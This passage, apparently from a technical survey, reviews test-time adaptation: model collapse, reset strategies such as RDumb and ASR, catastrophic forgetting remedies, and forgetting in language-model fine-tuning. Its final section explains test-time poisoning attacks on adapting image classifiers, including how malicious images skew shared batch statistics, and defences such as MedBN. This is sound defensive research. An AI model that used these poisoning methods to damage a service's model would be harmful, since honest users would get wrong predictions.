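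teacher ← β · teacher + (1 − β) · student,

with β usually set to 0.999. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, show that this only delays the problem. After n steps, the source model's share of the teacher is βⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors, and it passes those errors on to the next student.

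Their solution is to keep the teacher fixed as the source model. They tested four teacher-student methods on five long streams with two batch sizes, for 40 cases in total. Accuracy ended at least one point below the source model's in 21 cases with a moving teacher and in three with a frozen one. A frozen teacher can also limit how much the student improves. With batches of 64, it reduced the accuracy of CoTTA, one of the four methods, from 52.8% to 35.4% on 20 repetitions of the ImageNet-C sequence.

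On the longest stream, with batches of 64, the four methods with frozen teachers scored between 16.3% and 26.3%. The source model scored 16.8%, and recomputing the normalisation statistics alone scored 27.3%. Freezing the teacher prevented most of the damage, but the training did not improve on recomputing the statistics alone.

### SAR: filtering images and seeking flat minima

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at both the network and individual images for the causes of collapse. Batch normalisation was the least stable type of layer because its statistics depend on the batch. When images arrived in class order, Tent reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation from 18.0% to 2.1%.

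Models with group or layer normalisation are more stable but can still collapse. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation adapted well to Gaussian noise at severity 3, but at severity 5 it ended up giving every image the same label. During the collapse, its gradients grew sharply and then shrank almost to zero. They shrank because the gradient of entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, so further entropy steps can't undo a full collapse.

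Niu and colleagues' method, SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation), adds three protections to Tent:

1. It skips images whose predictions have an entropy above 0.4 × ln 1,000, or about 2.76 nats. This removes many images with large, unreliable gradients. Filtering by gradient size would be more direct, but gradient sizes differ between networks, while entropy always lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of classes. In one run on 50,000 noisy images, SAR used only 12,710 for its updates.
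2. It looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. The system first moves the weights a distance of 0.05 in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original weights. A bad update should do less harm in a flat region.
3. It restores the source model if the running average of the entropy becomes abnormally low.

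With a vision transformer, Tent's accuracy averaged 37.2% across tests with mixed corruptions, single images, and images sorted by class. Filtering out some images raised the average to 52.9%, which was most of the total gain. Adding the search for flat minima raised it to 55.8%, and then restoring the source model raised it to 57.1%.

The extended version, SAR², also keeps a running mean of the embeddings for each predicted class and averages these means into one central point. A balanced classifier should give every class equal probability at this point, so a strong preference for one class is a sign of bias. In the collapsing run, this bias grew rapidly early on. SAR² penalises it, along with strong correlations between embedding features. Because the class means are stored, both penalties work even when images arrive one at a time.

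The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, for a ResNet-50 with group normalisation (GN) and a vision transformer (ViT).

| Stream | Network | Source model | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes in order | GN | 30.6 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Classes in order | ViT | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
| Single images | GN | 30.6 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
| Single images | ViT | 29.9 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
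| 15 corruptions mixed | GN | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| 15 corruptions mixed | ViT | 29.9 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 61.2 |
| Classes in order, corruptions in succession | GN | 30.6 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 49.3 |
| Classes in order, corruptions in succession | ViT | 29.9 | 2.3 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

In the last two rows, the model kept its changes from one corruption to the next. In this setting, SAR did worse than the source model on the ResNet-50, although it did better in each of the other tests. SAR² stayed well above the source model throughout, but it took about twice as long to run as Tent (226 seconds against 110 for 50,000 images). The stream also covered each corruption only once, so the results don't show what happens over a much longer run.

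### CCC and periodic resets

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that short tests can hide collapse. It introduced a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), which applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to every image. From one image to the next, one corruption gradually fades while the other grows stronger. Press and colleagues measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on each combination, then chose sequences that kept it near 34%, 17% or 2%. If an adapting model's accuracy falls, harder images are therefore unlikely to be the cause. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the standard test of the time.

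The table shows a ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on that shorter test and on the three levels of CCC. ETA is a form of entropy minimisation that skips uncertain and repetitive images, and EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

| Method | Shorter test | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
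| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA did very well on the shorter test but was almost useless on CCC-Medium. Press and colleagues tested seven published gradient-based methods, and all except EATA did worse on CCC-Medium than the source model. On a vision transformer, EATA also fell below the source model (38.5% against 42.0%). Recomputing the statistics for each batch beat the source model at every level, because errors can't build up from one batch to the next.

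RDumb is ETA with a full reset to the source model every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. It works because ETA learns quickly. On corruptions held out from the main test, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps and then slowly declined. Resetting every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps gave similar accuracy (46.0%, 46.7% and 46.4%), but resetting every 125 steps left too little time to adapt, and accuracy fell to 42.1%.

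Despite its resets, RDumb can still do worse than the source model. When Sójka and colleagues ran it on drawings and other styles of image in batches of 10, it scored 51.5%, compared with 54.7% for the source model. Recomputed statistics alone scored 49.6%, so small batches probably caused the loss, and resetting the weights more often would not have fixed it.

### Choosing when to reset, and which layers

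Resets on a fixed schedule do not depend on the model's current state. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that they can come too early and discard useful adaptation, or too late, after the model has collapsed.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares RDumb's accuracy on CCC-Hard over the ten batches before and the ten batches after each reset. About 60% of resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points. The other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.6 points, and the model then took an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the time between resets. Averaged over all resets, accuracy immediately fell by about 2 points. This comparison doesn't include the main benefit of resetting, which is preventing later collapse.

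Their method, adaptive and selective reset (ASR), decides from the predictions when to reset and how much. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It averages the logits of all the images and converts the average into probabilities p. The concentration of the predictions is C = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, the negative of the entropy. It is close to zero when one class dominates and lower when the predictions are varied.
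2. It compares C with a running average of earlier values. If C is higher, it resets part of the network.
3. It resets more layers the further C is above the average, starting from the output. Earlier research had found that damage from wrong labels begins there.

For example, suppose a batch of three images has the logits (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). Their average gives each class a probability of one third, so C is −1.10. If all three images instead have the logits (4, 0, 0), the first class has a probability of 0.96 and C is −0.18. With a running average of −0.9, only the second batch would trigger a reset.

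ASR also pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier data back towards their past values, so a reset loses less of what the model has learned. It can be added to existing methods, and it did best with ROID, which repeatedly mixes the source model's weights into the adapted ones. The table gives percentage accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
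| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Lim, Hwang and Lee describe the result on CCC-Hard as a 44% improvement over the next best method, a gain of 6.8 points. On the other two levels, the gain over plain ROID was about 2 points. Both the timing of resets and how much of the network they covered mattered. In tests on some of the CCC-Hard runs, the full method scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% with fixed timing and 16.0% when every reset covered the whole network. Resets still lowered accuracy 38% of the time, but by an average of only 2.5 points, and the model recovered in 32 batches.

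The detector's performance depends heavily on how it combines predictions. When it averaged the images' probabilities instead of their logits, accuracy on CCC-Hard fell to 0.69%, below the source model's. Averaging logits gives more weight to confident predictions, which may reveal the start of a collapse sooner. The researchers chose ASR's settings on a small held-out part of CCC-Hard, the level where ASR gained most, but the same settings also worked on the other datasets they tried.

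Comparisons at this level of difficulty can also depend on the software. Press and colleagues reported 8.7% accuracy for EATA on CCC-Hard, which is better than the source model. When Lim, Hwang and Lee reran EATA in their own test framework, it got 0.8% and no longer beat the source model.

### When skewed data look like collapse

Suppose a car moves from a town to a motorway. In town, the model's predictions are spread over pedestrians, cyclists and cars. On the motorway, a working model labels almost everything "car", and so does a model that has collapsed to that label. The concentration C is close to zero in both cases, and the two models cannot be distinguished by their predictions for that batch.

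Lim, Hwang and Lee give two reasons not to worry much about false alarms caused by skewed data. First, if the data stay skewed, the running average rises and the system stops treating concentrated predictions as unusual. In one test with strongly uneven classes, ROID with ASR scored 49.1%, close to its 49.5% on balanced data. Second, they argue that even a false alarm can help, because a skewed batch produces skewed updates. On one sequence of corruptions, a more sensitive detector triggered more false alarms but raised accuracy.

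This is a good defence of ASR's resets, which take little compute and are usually partial. It's a weaker defence of using the same signal to alert an engineer that a model has failed, because each false alarm takes up someone's time. An operator can get better evidence by running a few stored images of different classes through the adapted model. A healthy model will still tell them apart after an hour on the motorway, while a collapsed one will label them all as cars. OriTTA runs a similar check on recent images it has stored, although it has to rely on predicted classes.

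### How long the tests are

Some current methods are more accurate on average than the source model over the longest standard stream, CCC. ROID with ASR beat the source model at every level of CCC, on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Many other methods still fail. In the same comparison on a ResNet-50, six methods published between 2022 and 2025 scored below the source model on CCC-Hard, even though that model was right only 1.3% of the time. Beating such a model doesn't make a system fit for use, since ROID with ASR still misclassified nearly four in five of those images.

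A run of 7.5 million images is long for a benchmark, but a camera recording 30 frames a second produces that many in less than three days of continuous use, or in about ten weeks if it is in a car driven an hour a day. Cars and factory cameras stay in service for years. A hospital department that reads 200 X-rays a day would need about a century to reach 7.5 million, so small batches and an uneven mix of patients are probably a greater danger there than the length of the stream.

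Sójka and colleagues extended one test to 100 repetitions of the ImageNet-C sequence. Even if each repetition used all 50,000 validation images for each of the 15 corruptions, the test would equal only about four weeks of video, made up of repeated images. A very slowly updated teacher (β = 0.9999) performed better than a frozen one after 20 repetitions but clearly worse after 100. Good results on a long stream are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a longer one.

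Full resets at fixed intervals partly avoid this problem. If the system restores all weights and any other stored state every 1,000 steps, no chain of updates is longer than 1,000 steps. Engineers can then test many chains of that length under different conditions. ASR usually resets only some layers and carries information across resets, which makes it more accurate on CCC but leaves the length of the chain unlimited.

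## Catastrophic forgetting and the methods that limit it

A model that adapts without collapsing can still lose some of its old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, even when the loss is small or gradual. Besides resets, several methods try to protect the old abilities while the model adapts, and most of them limit how much it can learn.

### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting is the fall in a model's performance on its original data or task after it has adapted to something else:

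forgetting = accuracy on the original data before adaptation − accuracy on the same data afterwards.

Measuring forgetting requires labelled test data from the original conditions. Suppose a car's model misses 2% of pedestrians in sunshine and 20% in fog. After adapting to a foggy week, it misses 5% in sunshine and 8% in fog. Its forgetting is the 3-percentage-point increase in sunshine, but tests in the fog would show only the improvement there. If the car meets 95% of its pedestrians in sunshine, its overall miss rate has risen from 2.9% to about 5.2%. The model may recover once the sun returns, but it would have to learn from its own predictions, which are now less reliable.

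Maharana and colleagues distinguish this from forgetting in ordinary continual learning, where a model learns a series of labelled tasks. An adapting model instead loses performance that its developers validated before deployment. The usual benchmarks don't measure this loss, because they average the error over corrupted images and never retest the model on clean ones. In one driving test in the survey, models trained on ordinary city scenes adapt to fog, night, rain and snow in turn, repeating the cycle ten times. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions of the image. CoTTA raised it from 56.7% to 59.3%, and the best method reached 62.2%. None of the four conditions is a clear day, so the scores don't show whether the models got worse on clear days.

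Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, measured forgetting by adapting a ResNet-50 to corrupted ImageNet images and then testing it on clean ones. Tent lowered clean accuracy even when they reset the model before each type of corruption, and more severe corruptions caused more forgetting. Without resets, the model collapsed, and its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell to zero after the first three types. The runs with resets are better evidence of forgetting, because in them Tent was still improving accuracy on the corrupted images. The test let the model keep adapting to the clean images, so it probably understates the errors a self-driving car would make just after fog lifts.

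### How new data damage old abilities

A model uses the same weights for old and new data, but the adaptation loss is computed only on the new data. Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and starts with θ = (1, 0). For an old input, (1, 0), it correctly predicts 1. For a new input, (1, 1), it also predicts 1, but the right answer is 2 (real adaptation would not have this answer). The gradient of the squared loss on the new input is (−2, −2), so gradient steps raise both weights equally until they reach (1.5, 0.5). The model then predicts the new input correctly, but its prediction for the old input has changed from 1 to 1.5.

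The weights (1, 1) would have fitted both inputs. Gradient descent didn't find them because nothing in the loss favoured them over (1.5, 0.5).

### EATA: a penalty on changing important weights

Niu and colleagues' method, EATA, adds such a preference without storing the old data. It minimises

entropy + β Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,source)²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and wᵢ is the Fisher information, a measure of how much weight i matters to the old predictions. The system calculates it once, before adaptation:

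1. It collects some unlabelled images from the original conditions. Niu and colleagues used 2,000, but 300 were enough for stable results.
2. The source model gives each image a pseudo-label.
3. For each image, the system computes the gradient of the pseudo-label loss for every weight it plans to adapt. It squares these gradients and averages them over the images.

Squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. If two images give gradients of 3 and −3 for one weight, its importance is 9. If they give 0.1 and −0.1 for another, its importance is 0.01, so changing the first weight incurs a penalty 900 times as large as changing the second by the same amount.

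In the example above, the old input doesn't use θ₂, so its importance is 0 and it can change freely. If θ₁ has any positive importance, the loss is lowest at (1, 1), where the model learns the new input without forgetting the old one.

This works only if the model has unimportant weights that can be changed to fit the new input. Suppose instead that fog halves the first feature and hides the second, so the new input is (0.5, 0) and its correct answer is 1. Fitting the new input requires θ₁ = 2, while fitting the old one requires θ₁ = 1. Without a penalty, the model predicts 1 for the new input and 2 for the old one. With a penalty of 0.25(θ₁ − 1)², θ₁ settles at 1.5, and the predictions are 0.75 and 1.5. The penalty halves the error on the old input but introduces an error of 0.25 on the new one.

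The penalty raised the average error on ImageNet-C at the highest severity only slightly, from 51.9% to 52.2%, and kept clean accuracy close to its original level even without resets. It needed just 9.8 MB of extra memory, because EATA adapts only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers.

Press and colleagues compared weak and strong settings of the penalty. The weak setting had higher accuracy on the shorter test of corruptions in sequence (46.7% against 41.8%), but the strong setting did better on CCC-Hard, which is longer (8.7% against 3.8%). An engineer who tuned the penalty on the shorter test would therefore have picked the worse setting for CCC-Hard.

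Press and colleagues also found that EATA's official code calculates the importance values from clean ImageNet validation images, although the method is supposed to work without access to the original data. This makes comparisons with other methods less fair, but it matters less in practice because a developer could calculate the values before release and ship them with the model.

### CoTTA: averaging and random restoration

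CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, can update every weight in the network. It combines three techniques:

1. A slowly averaged teacher supplies the targets for the student.
2. If the source model has low confidence in an image, the system averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of it. Otherwise it uses the teacher's ordinary prediction.
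3. After each update, the system restores a small random selection of the student's weights to their source values.

The first two make the pseudo-labels steadier, and the third limits forgetting. For each weight, the system draws m, which is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and sets

θ ← m · θ_source + (1 − m) · θ.

If p is 0.01, a weight has a 37% chance of going 100 steps without being restored and a 0.004% chance of going 1,000. Old changes therefore disappear gradually instead of all at once, as in a full reset. Restoration also erases useful changes, so the system has to keep relearning the same things during long periods of fog. Even with restoration, CoTTA's accuracy fell below the source model's on CCC.

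A survey by Maharana and colleagues describes several later methods that choose more carefully which weights to change. PETAL restores only weights with low Fisher information. PALM uses the uncertainty of the model's predictions to select which layers to adapt, and freezes the rest. Average error on CIFAR-10-C was 16.2% for CoTTA, 15.9% for PETAL and 15.5% for PALM. The survey takes many of its figures from the original papers, so these small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another. PALM relies on gradients computed without labels, which can be noisy, and its extra settings are hard to tune during deployment.

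EcoTTA freezes the whole source model and trains small networks attached to it. The source weights can't change, but the predictions also depend on the added networks, so accuracy in sunshine can still fall while they are active. Maharana and colleagues write that EcoTTA avoids catastrophic forgetting, but this is necessarily true only of the weights. EcoTTA limits the drop in accuracy with a penalty for moving far from the source model's features, and an operator can remove the added networks. However, developers have to train these networks on the original data before release, and small networks have less capacity to learn a large change.

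Teacher-student methods generally scored best in the survey, but they keep two copies of the network, which roughly doubles memory use. Maharana and colleagues also note that nobody has worked out a general theory of how much forgetting a given amount of adaptation must cause.

### Replay

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the training data. In the two-weight example, adding the old input to the loss makes (1, 1) the only solution that fits all the data. Replay can also protect abilities that depend on many weights together, which a separate penalty on each weight may miss. Because old examples take up part of each batch, the model learns less about the new conditions from the same amount of computation. Where old and new data conflict, as with the halved feature, replay produces a compromise between them.

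Maharana and colleagues treat the lack of access to the original training data as a defining constraint of continual test-time adaptation. A hospital usually can't let a manufacturer ship its patients' scans inside a product, and a small camera has no room for a full training set. Many devices could hold a few hundred images, so privacy is often a bigger obstacle than space to storing a small sample. Recent images collected during use, which NOTE stores, can't replace the original data because they come from the new conditions, have only pseudo-labels and may themselves be private.

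A language model can also generate its own replay data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that included some of its original training data and the unmodified model's answers to chat prompts. The developers could target this synthetic data at the abilities they wanted to keep. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, even at a high learning rate. Without replay, low learning rates also reduced forgetting but needed many more training steps.

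Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, argue that replay scales badly. As a model learns more, there is more old data it must be retrained on, and modern language models go through several stages of training whose results all need to be preserved.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and sparse updates

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, instead tried to change only the weights that a new fact needs. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model reads only 128 slots for each token. Some of these slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so training all of them still causes forgetting. The system therefore gives each slot a score:

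score = (slot's share of all reads in this batch) × log[(B + 1)/(b + 1)],

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. With B = 1,000, a slot that every general batch uses has a score of zero, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0. A slot that appears in only nine of them has its share multiplied by about 4.6. The system trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

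The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using paraphrases of a single fact for each update. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% after LoRA and by 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the new facts just as well. The model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 before the updates, so the absolute losses were smaller than these percentages suggest. Each method used the optimiser that suited it best, but sparse memory fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all three used the same one.

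The experiment covered only facts, which a retrieval system could look up without changing any weights. It also required a model with a built-in memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds memory layers to models after pretraining. It reports little forgetting with this method, whereas with full fine-tuning the model learned little and its performance on school mathematics problems was severely damaged.

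LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the model may also learn less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned model ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

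The learning rate can matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared the two methods on GPT-2 over a range of learning rates. For any LoRA model, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned more and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. The earlier finding that LoRA forgets less held only when the comparison was limited to the learning rate at which each method learned best. Similarly, *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that LoRA forgot least of six adapter methods in 9 of 12 settings, but forgot most in one where it used an unusually high learning rate.

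A penalty like EATA's can also reduce forgetting in LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA substantially lowered performance on the original data, and that penalising changes to important weights recovered about 4 percentage points. Strengthening the penalty preserved more old knowledge but reduced learning on the new task.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

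Forgetting also depends on the source of the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on answers from people or another model, whereas in reinforcement learning it trains on its own answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of training runs of each kind and found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same improvement on the new task. The amount of forgetting correlated closely with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved from their original values.

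For example, suppose a model answers wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in its usual style 30% of the time and correctly in an unfamiliar style 10% of the time. If supervised training teaches it to always give the correct answer in the unfamiliar style, the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over the new model's answers, is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and keeps the two correct ones in proportion, the divergence is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.9. Both methods make the model always right, but reinforcement learning changes it less.

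Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They attribute it to training on the model's own answers rather than to the KL divergence penalty that many reinforcement learning systems include. Answers from a recent version of the model may be enough, which would reduce the computation needed.

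*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) adds two qualifications from experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but adapted it more slowly, and KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting. A company that updates a coding assistant from programmers' corrections may therefore improve it faster than one that rewards the assistant's own suggestions, but it has more reason to retest all of the assistant's earlier abilities.

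## Malicious inputs in the adaptation data

Collapse and forgetting can happen with ordinary data, but anyone who can submit inputs to an adapting model can also try to damage it on purpose. Attackers have long been able to create adversarial examples, such as a picture of a stop sign altered slightly so that a classifier reads it as a different sign. If the model isn't updated, the harm is limited to the prediction for that picture. When the model adapts, an attacker can instead submit a picture that changes how it reads other people's pictures, which is a form of data poisoning. Poisoning used to require access to the training set, but with an adapting model, an attacker may only need to use the service like any other customer.

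### How one user's input affects another's

One user's input can affect how the model processes another's through shared batch statistics. Suppose a web service puts images from five users into one adaptation batch. In one channel, the four honest images have a value of 1 and the attacker's image has a value of 21. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 8, so the honest images are normalised to (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5. If the attacker's value had also been 1, they would have been normalised to 0. The later layers therefore receive different values for the honest images, even though those images and the network's weights are unchanged. One malicious image can shift many channels in this way.

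An attacker can also influence later batches if the system keeps its updates. When Tent takes a gradient step on a batch that contains malicious images, the new scales and shifts stay in place for the next batch, so those images can affect other users' results hours later. Episodic adaptation that restores the source model after every batch prevents this, but users who share a batch can still affect each other. Adapting to each image separately and then restoring the source model avoids both problems.

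The risk also depends on who supplies the data. If a car adapts only to its own camera, an attacker has to put something in front of that camera, whereas anyone can upload images to a public web service that adapts to its users' images.

### The first demonstrations

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who knew the model's current weights and could see every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker tried to make the model assign a chosen wrong label to one particular benign image. On ImageNet-C at medium severity, with batches of 200, the attack succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials with ten malicious images (5% of the batch) and in 58% to 81% with five, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded only about a quarter of the time when 5% of the batch was malicious, but in at least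 83% of trials when 20% was.

The attacker could also raise the error rate on the honest images as a whole. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images per batch raised it from 47.8% to 79.0% when the system only recomputed the normalisation statistics, and from 45.5% to 75.0% with Tent. Recomputing the statistics alone was no safer than Tent in this test. But Wu and colleagues aimed most of their attacks at the statistics, so their results don't show how much more harm an attack on the gradient steps could do.

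Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assumed a weaker attacker, who could not see the model's weights, its predictions or other users' images. This attacker did know which adaptation method the service used and had images similar to its training data. The most striking result was for DUA, a method that updates running averages of the normalisation statistics from one image at a time. Ten malicious images reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. (The paper's introduction attributes this drop to test-time training with rotation prediction, but the detailed results show that it belongs to DUA.)

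Tent was harder to damage. After 40 batches of 200 malicious images, its accuracy had fallen by 12.5 points on the foggy images in CIFAR-10-C and by 15.2 points on the low-contrast ones. A real service would rarely receive 8,000 malicious images in a row. When malicious inputs made up about a fifth of the stream, Tent lost between 2.9 and 11.6 points, depending on the type of image.

Adapting to ordinary images after an attack can repair much of the damage. The DUA model reached about 66% accuracy on blurred images after 500 ordinary ones, whether it had first received 50 or 500 malicious images. When the 500 ordinary images came before 500 malicious ones, accuracy was only 44.4%. An operator therefore can't protect such a model by letting it adapt to trustworthy data first. A model that minimises entropy is less likely to recover if an attack makes it collapse completely.

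Cong and colleagues tested four defences for the rotation method. Three failed to stop the attack: reducing the images' colour depth, compressing them, and randomly resizing and padding them. Training the source model on malicious examples before release worked, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images and made each pass over the training data take about 13 times as long.

### Replacing the mean with the median

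As a defence, *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median, the middle of the sorted values. For the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 21, the mean is 5 but the median is 1, so subtracting the median gives the benign images the correct value of 0.

A single malicious value can move the mean any distance. The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as the attacker supplies fewer than half of all the values, but it can still move within that range. If the honest values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, adding two malicious values of 21 raises the median from 3 to 4.

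MedBN does not protect the standard deviation in the same way, because it still averages the squared distances from the median. In the first example, this average is 400/5 = 80, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.9, slightly worse than the 8 from ordinary batch normalisation. Two honest images whose values differ by 1 would be only 0.11 apart after normalisation, making them harder to distinguish in later layers. Park and colleagues also tried a measure of spread based on medians. It resisted attacks well but lowered accuracy substantially, so they did not adopt it.

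The attacker in the MedBN tests knew the model, the defence, the whole batch and the correct labels. The table shows percentages for a system that only recomputes the statistics, using either the mean or the median. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch on the two CIFAR datasets and 10% on ImageNet-C.

| Measure | Statistic | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks on one chosen image | Mean | 83.9 | 91.8 | 97.8 |
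| | Median | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Error on honest images under a general attack | Mean | 31.0 | 59.8 | 81.5 |
| | Median | 22.3 | 48.6 | 69.7 |
| Error without an attack | Mean | 14.9 | 40.1 | 66.6 |
| | Median | 15.2 | 40.8 | 69.6 |

MedBN stopped almost all attacks on a chosen image in two of the three datasets. Even without an attack, though, it reduced accuracy slightly on CIFAR and by nearly 3 percentage points on ImageNet-C. With MedBN in place, the general attack still raised the error on CIFAR-10-C by about 7 points. When malicious images made up 40% of the batch, attacks on a chosen CIFAR-10-C image succeeded 38% of the time.

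A running average that starts from the stored statistics provides much of this protection without the median, because each batch changes it only partly. Using means instead of medians, it reduced the success rate of attacks on a chosen image to 18.2% on CIFAR-10-C and 11.0% on ImageNet-C. Adding the median lowered these rates to 8.7% and 0.3%. Wu and colleagues had earlier blended the stored and batch statistics, and used only the stored ones in some of the later layers. On ImageNet-C, this roughly halved their attack's success rate with almost no loss of accuracy.

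Discarding uncertain images, as SAR and EATA do, is a less reliable defence. Park and colleagues found that the model was often confident about the malicious images. Malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% of the images that passed the filter.

### How much the attacker needs to know

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that the earlier experiments exaggerated the danger, because a web service doesn't normally show users its current weights or each other's images. They also object that the attacker in Cong and colleagues' study submits all the malicious images before adaptation begins. This objection is only partly fair, since that study also tested streams that mixed malicious and ordinary inputs.

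Su and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who knows only the model's starting weights, sees only the predictions for its own images, and has to submit these images while the service is running. An attacker could realistically know the starting weights, because many services build on publicly released models. The table shows the percentage error on images from honest users when the attacks were spread evenly through the stream. "Restricted earlier attack" is Wu and colleagues' attack under these restrictions, and "worst attack" is the tested attack that harmed each method most.

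| Dataset | Method | No attack | Restricted earlier attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Source model | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| | Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 |
| | EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| | SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| | CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| | ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet-C | Source model | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| | Tent | 63.5 | 67.2 | 78.0 |
| | SAR | 61.3 | 62.9 | 72.6 |
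| | CoTTA | 63.0 | 64.1 | 68.8 |
| | ROID | 53.4 | 57.0 | 59.9 |

The objection holds for the earlier attack, which did little harm to most methods once the attacker lost access to other users' images. But Su and colleagues designed new attacks for these conditions, and one made Tent far less accurate than the source model on CIFAR-10-C. Keeping the current weights secret hardly helped, since the same attack produced an error of 73.6% with access to them and 73.9% without.

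The choice of adaptation method mattered much more. CoTTA and ROID lost less than 3 points on CIFAR-10-C even under the worst attack. On ImageNet-C, all four adapting methods remained more accurate under attack than the source model. An operator who cares only about average accuracy could therefore gain from adapting, even with some hostile users.

Su and colleagues tested which protections helped by adding them one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. Without protection, the error was 73.9% under the new attack that harmed Tent most. Skipping uncertain images lowered this to 35.9%, and also requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image lowered it to 20.1%. Adding a slowly averaged teacher made little difference. Against a second attack, which used images the model was confident about, skipping uncertain images lowered the error only from 54.1% to 46.2%,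 but all three protections together lowered it to 20.2%.

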